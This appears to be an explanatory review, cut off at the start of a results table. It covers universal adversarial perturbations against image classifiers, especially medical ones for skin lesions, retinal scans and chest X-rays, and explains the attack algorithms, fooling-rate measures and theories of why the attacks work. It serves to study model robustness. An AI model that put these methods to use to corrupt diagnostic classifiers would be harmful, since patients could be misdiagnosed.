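# Universal adversarial perturbations against medical image models, and whether architecture affects their success

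## What is a universal adversarial perturbation, and how is its success measured?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small, fixed pattern that, when added to images, makes a classifier get most of them wrong. The attacker computes the pattern once and can then add it to images taken later. The idea comes from research on everyday photographs, but it is a particular concern in medicine, where researchers have built classifiers for photographs of skin lesions, scans of the retina and chest X-rays. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) attacked seven kinds of network on these three tasks. They reported success rates above 80% with almost invisible patterns, and concluded that the vulnerability "depended very little on the model architecture" (how a network's layers are arranged and connected).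 Whether the results support that conclusion depends in large part on what a success rate of 80%, or of 50%, means.

### Classifiers and gradients

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255, which makes 150,528 numbers in all. A classifier is a long formula that turns such a list into one score for each label it knows: two scores if it sorts chest X-rays into normal and pneumonia, a thousand if it names everyday objects. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score of label $k$ and there are $K$ labels, then

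$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(z_i)}$$

and the model's answer is the label with the highest probability. The probabilities always add up to one over the known labels, so a two-label X-ray model will answer "normal" or "pneumonia" even to a photograph of a shoe.

The formula contains millions of adjustable constants, called weights, and training adjusts them. A training program runs the model on images with known labels and computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. The program then computes the gradient, which describes how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It moves all the weights a short way against the gradient to lower the loss, and repeats these steps many times to produce a trained model.

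An attacker can turn the same calculation round. He leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The result is a map which gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers, whether a slight increase would make the model more wrong or less. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this map in the simplest possible way:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

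Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label and $L$ the loss. Every number in the image changes by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In the best-known example, a network that had recognised a panda labelled the altered picture a gibbon, though each number changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

Goodfellow and his co-authors used a simple model to explain how such a small perturbation can have such a large effect. The model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w \cdot x$, so adding a pattern $\eta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If the attacker gives each element of $\eta$ the size $\epsilon$ and the sign of the matching weight, every element changes the score in the same direction, and the total change is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight and $n$ the number of pixel values. No pixel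 value changes by more than $\epsilon$, yet the effect grows with the size of the image. The effects of a random pattern have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so the expected change is zero and the typical change grows only with the square root of $n$. For a 224 by 224 colour image and weights of equal magnitude, the aligned pattern moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random pattern of the same strength. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the argument to carry over. Other researchers have proposed other explanations, such as overfitting.

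An image altered to mislead a model in this way is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the phenomenon for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, credits a second group with discovering it independently that year, and traces the idea back to work on spam filters in 2004 and, before that, to 1988.

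### From one image to nearly all

The early attacks were image-specific, so the attacker needed each image and had to compute a new pattern for it. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), a paper on attacks that must respect the rules of a particular domain, notes that a universal perturbation works without access to the exact input. In a hospital, an attacker using image-specific perturbations would have to run an optimisation on every scan on its way to the classifier, while one using a universal perturbation could add the same stored pattern to any scan.

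That such a pattern exists at all was the surprise of a paper which researchers usually cite by its publication year, 2017. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(C(x+v) \ne C(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

This means that the pattern is no larger than a limit $\xi$, and adding it to a randomly drawn image $x$ changes the model's answer $C$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. They built their patterns up gradually from a sample of training images. Then they added them to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. None of these validation images had been used to compute the patterns. The first two columns of figures below give the percentage of images whose label changed, under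 two ways of limiting the pattern's size. The last column gives results for a later method, as listed in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021).

| Network | 2017 method, L2 limit | 2017 method, L-infinity limit | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 96.5% (AlexNet) |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | – |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 97.4% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 96.4% |
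| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 90.2% |

The paper's best-known result is that every network in the table fails on most images. The order of the networks is much less stable. VGG-16 is the most vulnerable of the six under the L2 limit but nearly the least vulnerable under the L-infinity limit, and with the later method it is again more vulnerable than ResNet-152. Results for the same method can also vary between papers. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports 84.28% for the 2017 algorithm on AlexNet, of which CaffeNet is a close variant, and 97.19% for its own algorithm. So a ten-point gap between two architectures, measured with one algorithm and one kind of limit, is weak evidence that they differ in vulnerability.

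Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors used a non-targeted attack, in which any change to the model's answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the label, for instance "melanoma" for every mole, and changes the pixels to lower the loss for that label instead of raising it for the true one. For a single image with only two possible labels, the two attacks are equivalent because there is only one wrong answer. They still differ for a universal perturbation, because a targeted pattern should drive both classes to one label, whereas a non-targeted pattern may do that or may swap the two.

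All the figures in the table come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the model's weights and so compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. NIST defines these terms more broadly, by knowledge of the whole system including the training data, and uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without access to the target model can compute the perturbation on their own model and hope that it also works on the target. When it does, this is called transfer, and the 2017 paper found a fair amount of it.

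### The architectures

Most networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly the patch at each position matches each filter. The next layer does the same with the previous layer's output. Families of convolutional networks differ in how they connect the layers.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG, the plainest of the architectures, which stacks layers of 3 by 3 filters. VGG16 and VGG19 are named for their 16 and 19 layers with weights. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet, which uses shortcuts to add each block's input back to its output. Each block then only has to learn a correction, which made networks of up to 152 layers trainable on ImageNet.

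Inception, the family to which GoogLeNet belongs, runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins the results. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced Inception V3, the version most common in medical work, which replaces large filters with sequences of smaller ones to save computation. Inception ResNet V2 adds ResNet's shortcuts to Inception's modules. DenseNet, introduced in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), uses shortcuts most extensively. Every layer within a block receives the outputs of all the layers before it, laid side by side instead of summed.

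The vision transformer does not use convolution. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and fed these, like the words of a sentence, to a transformer, the design behind modern language models. At every layer, each patch can draw on information from any other patch. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions about images, such as that a feature is worth detecting wherever it appears, while a transformer must learn most of these from data. According to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), vision transformers scored a few points below convolutional networks of equal size when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them after training on much larger collections.

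Researchers rarely train a medical image classifier from scratch, because medical datasets are small. Hirano and colleagues had 1,800 chest X-rays for training, while ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs. They therefore started with networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs (pretraining), replaced the last layer with one that had an output for each diagnosis, and continued training all the layers on medical images (fine-tuning). All seven of their architectures were pretrained on the same photographs, so comparing them shows how architectures differ given that pretraining, but it cannot by itself show how networks with different pretraining would behave.

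### How small is small?

Two measures of size, or norms, are in common use. If $v_i$ is the change to the $i$-th number in the image, then

$$\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm combines the changes across the whole image and does not limit how they are spread. An L2 norm of 2,000, the limit in the 2017 paper, could be a change of about 5 grey levels to every number in a 224 by 224 colour image, or a change from full black to full white in about 61 of the numbers and no change in the rest.

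Neither number means much without knowing how large the images are, so authors often state the relative size, the norm of the pattern as a percentage of the average norm of an image in the dataset:

$$\zeta = 100\% \times \frac{\|v\|_p}{\text{average of } \|x\|_p}$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation to 2,000 in L2 norm and 10 in L-infinity norm. Each limit is about 4% of the average ImageNet image's norm, which they put at about 50,000 in L2 and 250 in L-infinity. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) still describes an L-infinity limit of 10 out of 255 as the most common choice.

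However, two patterns of 4% can differ in size. A pattern that uses its full L-infinity allowance of 10 on every number of a 224 by 224 image has an L2 norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the L2 limit. Percentages can also mislead in comparisons between datasets. Hirano and his co-authors allowed 6% for retinal scans and 4% for chest X-rays. Their retinal scans are dark, with an average L2 norm of 15,077, while their X-rays average 40,738. The retinal limit is therefore about 900 in L2, little more than half the X-ray limit of about 1,630. In L-infinity, where both kinds of image average 253, the retinal limit is the larger one, at about 15 grey levels against 10.

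### Counting successes

The standard measure for a non-targeted attack is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the pattern. For a set of $N$ images,

$$R_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[C(x+v) \ne C(x)\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the label changed and 0 if it did not. The comparison is with the model's own earlier answer and not with the truth. If the model had called a benign mole malignant and the pattern happens to correct it, that image counts as fooled.

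Some papers measure success differently. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, defines the fooling rate as the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), which concerns large pretrained networks for microscope slides of tissue, reports the drop in accuracy. This drop can't exceed the share of all images whose predicted label changes, because every newly misclassified image has changed its label, and some label changes correct earlier errors. The three measures give similar results for an accurate model. The choice between them hardly matters for Hirano's seven networks on chest X-rays, where they averaged 98.4% accuracy, but it could shift a result by several percentage points on skin lesions, where they averaged 87.3%.

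For a targeted attack at label $y$ the measure is the targeted success rate, the share of perturbed images that receive the label the attacker wanted:

$$R_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[C(x+v) = y\big]$$

Some images receive the label $y$ even without an attack, and their share is the baseline for the targeted success rate. In the skin-lesion test of Hirano and colleagues, the baseline was about 65% for an ordinary mole (melanocytic nevus) and about 10% for melanoma. A targeted success rate of 90% is therefore a much larger increase over the baseline for melanoma than for an ordinary mole.

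Any perturbation will change the model's labels for a few borderline images, so both rates need a control. The usual control is a random pattern of the same norm, which measures the effect of noise alone. Any success above the control's rate is due to the universal pattern's direction, not its size. On CaffeNet, at an L2 norm of 2,000, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors changed 10% of labels with random patterns and 85% with the universal one. In the medical study, the random controls ranged from 0.2% to 16.7%.

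### The one-class ceiling

Universal perturbations tend to push images towards a few favoured labels. The 2017 paper noticed this on ImageNet and spoke of dominant labels. The medical literature calls them dominant classes. In the extreme case the perturbed model gives every image the same label, and the fooling rate then has a definite value. Let $q_k$ be the share of clean images that the model labels $k$. If the pattern sends everything to $k$, those images keep their label, all the others change theirs, and

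$$R_f = 1 - q_k$$

This limit, the one-class ceiling, is close to $1 - 1/K$ when $K$ classes are equally common and the model is accurate, because $q_k$ is then close to $1/K$. With ImageNet's thousand labels, the ceiling is 99.9%, too high to matter in practice. It is 75% with four balanced classes, as in the retinal test set, which has 840 images per class, and 50% with two.

On a balanced two-class task, a higher fooling rate need not mean a worse failure once the rate is above 50%. Suppose a model correctly classifies the whole chest X-ray test set, which has 270 normal images and 270 of pneumonia, until an attacker adds a pattern that makes it answer "normal" every time. Only the labels of the pneumonia images change, so the fooling rate is 50%, but the model misses every case of pneumonia and its answer no longer depends on the patient. A pattern that swapped the two labels throughout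 would score 100%, yet a doctor who knew about it could recover every diagnosis by reversing the answers, which is impossible when the model always gives the same answer.

When classes are unequal in size, the highest possible fooling rate depends on which label the images end up with. In the skin-lesion data, a pattern that made a model classify every image as an ordinary mole could reach a fooling rate of only about 35%, whereas one that made it classify every image as melanoma could reach about 90%.

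A lower fooling rate does not necessarily mean that an architecture is more robust. On chest X-rays, VGG16 and VGG19 had fooling rates of about 50%, well below those of the other five networks. But Hirano and colleagues also tabulated the predicted labels for each true diagnosis. Under the L2 limit, VGG16 labeled most of the perturbed X-rays pneumonia, and VGG19 labeled most of them normal.

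## How can one perturbation fool a model on many images?

An attacker can build a universal perturbation out of many image-specific steps. In the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a program starts from a pattern $v$ of zeros and takes the images of a sample one at a time. If adding $v$ to an image already changes the model's label, the program goes on to the next image. Otherwise it computes the small extra step $\Delta v$ that would change the label, and adds this step to the pattern. Many such steps would soon make the pattern too large, so each time the program also shrinks the total back to the allowed size:

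$$v \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{\xi}(v + \Delta v)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{\xi}$ maps a pattern to the nearest one whose norm is at most $\xi$. Under an L2 limit, it scales the whole pattern down, and under an L-infinity limit, it clips each value to the range $[-\xi, \xi]$. The program goes through the sample repeatedly until the fooling rate on the sample is high enough.

This procedure is not guaranteed to succeed. A step that fools the tenth image may undo the effect on the first nine, and shrinking the pattern weakens its effect on all of them. The method works only if the steps for different images point in similar enough directions to add up. It can also produce more than one pattern. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the sample for GoogLeNet, they got five patterns that looked alike but were nearly at right angles to one another (their normalised inner products did not exceed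 0.1).

### Choosing the step

The 2017 method takes its steps from DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the shortest way to a different label. The decision boundary between two labels is the set of images for which the model gives both labels the same score. DeepFool treats this boundary as flat near the image, moves the image straight to it, and repeats this from the new position until the label changes. If the score really is a weighted sum, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with positive scores for one class and negative scores for the other, then the boundary is flat and one step is enough:

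$$\Delta v = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w \qquad\text{with length}\qquad \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

The medical studies use a cruder step than DeepFool's. In *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) attacked two versions of COVID-Net, an open-source network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They replaced DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and his co-authors, because DeepFool needs more computation and can only produce non-targeted attacks. The gradient step is the same size however far the image is from the boundary, so it can fall short. The program therefore keeps a step only if it changes the image's label.

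Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, reduced to its signs (for an L-infinity limit) or divided by its own length (for an L2 limit). The two kinds of attack then differ in a sign and a label:

$$\Delta v = +\epsilon\, g\big(x+v,\, C(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \Delta v = -\epsilon\, g\big(x+v,\, y\big)$$

The non-targeted step, on the left, uses the model's prediction for the clean image, $C(x)$, in place of the true diagnosis, so the attacker does not need to know what the X-rays show. The targeted step, on the right, uses the label $y$ that the attacker wants. The rest of the loop is the same, except that the targeted version skips images the model already labels $y$ and keeps a step only if it produces $y$.

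Newer methods update the perturbation using gradients from whole batches of images, much as a network's weights are trained, instead of looping over images one at a time. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues report that these methods reach higher fooling rates than the DeepFool-based algorithm, which they describe as slow. All these methods need the model's gradients, so a black-box attacker, who doesn't have access to them, has to search by trial and error instead.

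### A toy example

A simple model might take only two numbers per image and compute the score $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, labeling the image "pneumonia" if the score is positive and "normal" if it is negative. Three images score 5, 10 and −5. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so a shift of length 2.5 in the opposite direction is (−1.5, −2). Adding this shift to any image changes its score by $3(-1.5) + 4(-2) = -12.5$.

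| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 5 | 10 | −5 | – |
| 2.5 against the weights | −7.5 | −2.5 | −17.5 | 2/3 |
| 2.5 along the weights | 17.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 1/3 |

The shift against the weights moves the first two images to "normal" and pushes the third further into that class. This fools 2/3 of the images, which is the one-class ceiling because the third was already labeled "normal". A longer shift would not fool more, and a shift in the opposite direction fools only the third image.

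The 2017 method would run into this conflict on the same three images. It would take a step of length 1 against the weights to change the first image's class, then another step of length 1 to change the second's. The third image would then score −15, so changing its class would take a step of length 3 the other way, which would return the first two to their original class. The next pass would repeat the cycle, so the method would never fool more than two images at once. A targeted attack at "normal" avoids this conflict because it skips the third image.

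The same limit applies to linear models with more than two labels. If each label $k$ has its own weights $w_k$, a pattern $v$ raises the score of label $k$ by $w_k \cdot v$ on every image. Any image to which the model already gave the label whose score rises most will keep that label, because no other label gains as much. The fooling rate therefore cannot exceed the one-class ceiling for that label.

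Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) state in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that one vector can fool a linear model on at most half the data when there are two balanced classes. To exceed that limit, an attacker needs a model with a curved boundary, where one shift can move some images out of a class and others into it. Fooling rates on chest X-rays exceeded the limit for five of the seven networks in the 2021 study, so the boundaries of those five cannot be flat.

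### Correlated boundaries

The toy example works only because one set of weights determines the shortest path to the boundary for all three images. In a deep network, the direction of that path can differ from image to image. If these directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that changes the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need an L2 norm of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet images, ten times the norm of their universal perturbations. They concluded that the boundaries around different images must have something in common.

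To measure this, they computed the smallest image-specific perturbation for each of many images. Such a perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near that image. They scaled the perturbations to equal length and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of a matrix show how many independent directions its columns mainly lie along. Only one singular value would be nonzero for a linear two-class model, while many would be similar in size if the columns pointed in random directions. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the perturbations. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes the same pattern in image-specific perturbations for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

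The researchers then tested whether these shared directions were enough to fool the network. They took a random vector of norm 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used in the calculation. The vector fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for ordinary random patterns and 85% for the full algorithm.

A small space of directions helps because more of a random vector's length points towards the boundary. To reach a flat boundary at distance 1, a random vector in $m$ dimensions needs a length of about $\sqrt{m}$, which is 10 for 100 dimensions but 388 for a whole colour image. In their follow-up, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a theorem based on this for flat boundaries, but it has two weaknesses as an explanation. First, it guarantees only that either $v$ or $-v$ will fool most images, as in the toy example, where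 each image needed one or the other. Second, the space of shared directions in deep networks usually has more dimensions than there are labels, so the pattern the theorem guarantees can be much larger than the ones attackers actually find.

An attack from outside image recognition also relies on shared directions. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) studies neural networks that recover messages from noisy signals. It derives a universal direction in a single calculation from a second-moment matrix, which summarises many samples much as the singular-value analysis does.

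### Curved boundaries

When the decision boundary curves around an image, a perturbation can change the label whether it is added or subtracted. Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from such a boundary, and the region with the image's label fits inside a circle of radius 10. The image is then 9 from the centre, and moving it parallel to the nearest stretch of boundary, in either direction, takes it out of the region after a distance of at most $\sqrt{10^2 - 9^2} \approx 4.4$. With a flat boundary, the same move would never change the label. If the boundary curves this way along the same direction for most images, one perturbation fools most of them, and so does its negative.

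Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a version of this argument and tested it on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. From 100 training images, they found the directions along which the boundary curved most on average. Random vectors from the space of these directions fooled nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images to do so. Random vectors from the space of directions perpendicular to the boundary, the kind used in the singular-value analysis, fooled far fewer. On CaffeNet, the boundary curved strongly along a pattern from the original algorithm, which does not use curvature, but was almost flat along random directions.

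This is better evidence than the 38% result because it compares the two explanations on the same network, and the one based on curved boundaries predicts nearly the whole effect. It is also narrower evidence, since the 85% comes from one small network with ten labels. The curvature explanation differs from the weighted-sum explanation that Goodfellow and his co-authors gave for image-specific perturbations. Both can be correct, since a boundary may be flat enough near a single image for one gradient step to work and still curve over the longer distances that a universal pattern covers.

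### Why one label dominates

Neither account of the boundary yet explains why perturbed images mostly end up with the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each ImageNet label to the label that most of its images received under attack. The graph fell into separate groups, and in each group nearly all the arrows led to one label. They suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so that a shift in almost any direction is likely to end in one of them, but they did not measure the regions.

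Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) gave a more specific explanation in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, after repeating the curvature calculation separately for each class. They found that each class has its own directions in image space. For example, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes raised a CIFAR-10 network's score for "frog" until it classified a deer as a frog, and the score rose largely regardless of what the photograph showed. Other directions drove images out of the frog class. On this account, a universal perturbation has a dominant class because it lies along a direction that the network associates with that class. Along the most strongly curved directions, the sign of the pattern mattered little, so subtracting the stripes also raised the frog score. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, adding and subtracting the stripes would have opposite effects, so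 the result also supports the curvature explanation.

Jetley and colleagues then showed that the networks use these same directions to classify ordinary images correctly. Suppressing a network's response to them made the network more robust but less accurate.

None of these experiments used medical images, but the COVID-19 study found an extreme case of a dominant class. Non-targeted patterns of 2% relative size made both COVID-Net models label almost every X-ray COVID-19. The test set had 31 COVID-19 images out of 231, so a model that always gave this answer would be wrong on 200 of them, or 86.6%. Hirano and colleagues, who counted errors against the true diagnosis, reported error rates between 85.7% and 87.4%, so their attack had reached the level expected when every image gets that label.

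The make-up of the training images may be enough to explain why COVID-19 became the dominant label. The attack used the models' training set, which contained 7,966 normal X-rays, 5,451 of other pneumonia and only 152 of COVID-19. If a perfectly accurate model started labelling every image normal, 41% of the labels would change, compared with nearly 99% if it labelled every image COVID-19. An algorithm that adds a step for every image not yet fooled will take most of its steps on images from the two common classes, and COVID-19 is the only label that images from both classes can change to. This explanation does not need the hypothesis of large regions, and a class with 152 examples is not an obvious candidate for a large region.

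The imbalance may also explain why targeted attacks on the smaller COVID-Net model had uneven results, because the sample had too few COVID-19 images to influence the patterns much. At 1% relative size, patterns targeting "normal" or "pneumonia" left almost all the COVID-19 images correctly labelled, while a pattern targeting COVID-19 caused about 80% of the other images to be given that label. But class sizes cannot fully explain dominant labels, since VGG16 and VGG19 had opposite dominant classes in the 2021 study after training on the same chest X-rays.

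An attack with a high average fooling rate can also be much less effective on some classes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that one attack on VGG-16 had an overall fooling rate of 46% on ImageNet, but the rate was below 20% for 77 of the thousand classes and above 80% for 37.

### The pattern as a feature

If a direction in image space can stand for "frog", the network may be recognising the perturbation itself. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) by running VGG19 on an image alone, on a perturbation alone, and on the two added together. Each run gives a thousand scores, and they calculated how closely the scores for the sum correlated with those for each part.

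They first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum of the two photographs the same label as one of them, and in 96% of these cases that photograph had the higher correlation. Next they took a universal perturbation that targeted the label "sea lion". The scores for the perturbed image followed those for the perturbation, and their correlation with the clean image was close to zero. When they added random noise instead, even at a fairly high level, the correlation with the clean image was still 0.91. Zhang and his co-authors concluded that the universal pattern contains features of its own and that the image acts as noise to it.

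The detailed analysis follows one photograph and one target label, with further cases in a supplement. The result was weaker for non-targeted patterns, which still outweighed the image but by less. With image-specific perturbations, the scores stayed closer to those of the original image even though the label had changed, so this explanation applies to universal perturbations and not to adversarial examples in general. The explanation also predicts that if the images are only noise, the attacker should not need images of the right kind. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing targeted patterns from unrelated photographs, and these worked about as well as earlier ones computed from the original training data.

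*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) measured how evenly the activity in a layer is spread over its neurons. It converted the activations into proportions $p_k$ with a softmax and computed their entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which falls as the activity becomes concentrated in fewer neurons. Clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deep layers the perturbed images had much lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation on its own. The pattern was similar in all seven networks examined, including versions of ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet.

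Some evidence suggests that the attack works by lowering entropy, though low entropy could still be a side effect. The researchers retrained the networks to correctly classify images altered to lower the entropy, without using any universal perturbations, and the average success of targeted patterns fell from 79% to 3%. This is expected if the attack relies on a few dominant features, but training on altered images can also make a network more robust for other reasons.

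In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) computed targeted universal perturbations for a ResNet-18 with ten groups of ImageNet classes. When magnified, the perturbations contained recognisable bird shapes, dog and cat heads and outlines of cars, and the most recognisable patches were also the most effective when used alone. The perturbations still had some effect after being shifted sideways or upwards, whereas the effect of image-specific perturbations dropped to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

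Another experiment by Park and his co-authors fits the feature explanation less well. They trained new networks on images whose only connection with their labels was an added perturbation, then tested them on ordinary photographs. Networks trained with image-specific perturbations were right 74.5% of the time, and those trained with universal ones only 23.2%, where guessing would give 10%. A universal pattern looks more like a bird to a person, but a new network learns less about birds from it. Universal perturbations seem to exploit a few cues to which the attacked network responds very strongly, rather than the broad range of cues that help to recognise the class. A survey by Zhang and colleagues attributes this strong response to networks' high sensitivity to fine detail, which a faint pattern can supply.

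### Why training produces shared directions

Theorists have asked whether ordinary training creates such weaknesses even where the data would allow a robust model. They study artificial data in $k$ clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. In the simplest case, the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and lie $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, where $d$ is the number of values per image. The clusters are then far apart, so a model that recognised each one separately could withstand any shift of length up to the order of $\sqrt{d}$.

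Now suppose that the model uses a single weighted sum, whose weights are the centres of one class added together minus those of the other. An image at a centre scores $d$ or $-d$, and the weight vector has length $\sqrt{kd}$. A shift against the weights therefore takes the image to the boundary after

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

With 100 clusters, this is a tenth of $\sqrt{d}$, and the same shift works for every cluster in the class. The other class needs the opposite shift, as in the toy example.

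Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent does lead a network with one hidden layer to average the clusters in roughly this way. They also proved that the weakness disappears if the network learns to identify the individual clusters, not just the two classes, and saw similar effects in experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10. Medical classifiers with very few labels may share this weakness, since a label such as "pneumonia" covers many different appearances, but nobody in these studies tested this on medical images.

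*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proved that one small perturbation can fool a network on all the images in its training set. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the result to new images and showed that the perturbation depends only on how the data are distributed, not on the particular image or trained network. If the same held for real classifiers, models trained on the same images would share a weakness whatever their architecture. However, the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, and only their width can vary. Experiments with deeper networks fit the proof less well. Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transferred much less effectively than image-specific ones, even between two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

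## How often do universal perturbations succeed on medical images?

In the 2021 study, universal perturbations changed between 70% and 92% of the labels that Inception V3 gave to new medical images. Hirano and colleagues examined this network most closely because well-known earlier work on the same three diagnostic tasks had used it. The rates differ mainly because of how many classes each task has and how evenly the images fall into them, so the differences are weak evidence of which task is the most vulnerable.

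### The images

The skin-lesion photographs came from ISIC 2018, a public collection of 10,015 images in seven classes: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, precancers and early surface cancers (actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease), ordinary moles, benign keratoses, vascular lesions, and dermatofibromas (harmless lumps of fibrous tissue). The classes differ greatly in size. Of the 3,015 photographs that Hirano and his co-authors set aside for testing, 2,016 show ordinary moles and only 39 show dermatofibromas.

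The retinal scans are optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which use reflected light to show a cross-section of the retina. Their four classes are a normal retina and three diseases: abnormal blood vessels growing under the retina (choroidal neovascularization, or CNV), swelling caused by diabetes, and drusen, the deposits seen in early macular degeneration. The chest X-rays are either normal or show pneumonia. For each task, the researchers used only an equal number of images per class, drawn from archives of 109,309 scans and 5,856 X-rays.

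| Task | Classes | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of Inception V3 | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 7,000 | 3,015 | 87.7% | 66.9% |
| Retinal OCT | 4 | 7,840 | 3,360 | 95.5% | 25% |
| Chest X-ray | 2 | 1,800 | 540 | 97.6% | 50% |

The last column, which follows from the class counts, shows that the skin classifier was the weakest of the three even before any attack, since calling every lesion an ordinary mole would be right two times in three. During training, Hirano and colleagues showed the network the rare skin classes more often than they occur, to make up for the imbalance. They computed every perturbation from the training images and measured its success on the test images.

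### The patterns in grey levels

The non-targeted patterns had a relative size of 4% on skin lesions and chest X-rays and 6% on OCT scans. Under the L-infinity limit, these percentages can be converted into grey levels because the L-infinity norm of an image is its brightest value. This value averaged 237 for the skin photographs, so 4% is about 9.5 grey levels, compared with 10 for an X-ray and 15 for an OCT scan. A red value of 120 in a skin photograph could become anything from about 110 to 130.

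If the pattern spread its whole L2 allowance evenly across the network's 299 by 299 pixel input, it would change each pixel value in a skin photograph by about 7 grey levels. The change would be about 5 grey levels for an X-ray and 3 for an OCT scan, if each pixel of a grey image counts once.

Hirano and colleagues describe the patterns as almost imperceptible. They support this with side-by-side clean and perturbed images, but they did not test whether a dermatologist or radiologist would notice the patterns.

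### Non-targeted attacks

The table gives the fooling rates for Inception V3, with the random controls in brackets and the one-class ceiling in the last column. For skin lesions, that ceiling depends on the label, so the table shows a range covering the two dominant classes that Hirano and colleagues found under the L2 limit.

| Task | L2 limit | L-infinity limit | One-class ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
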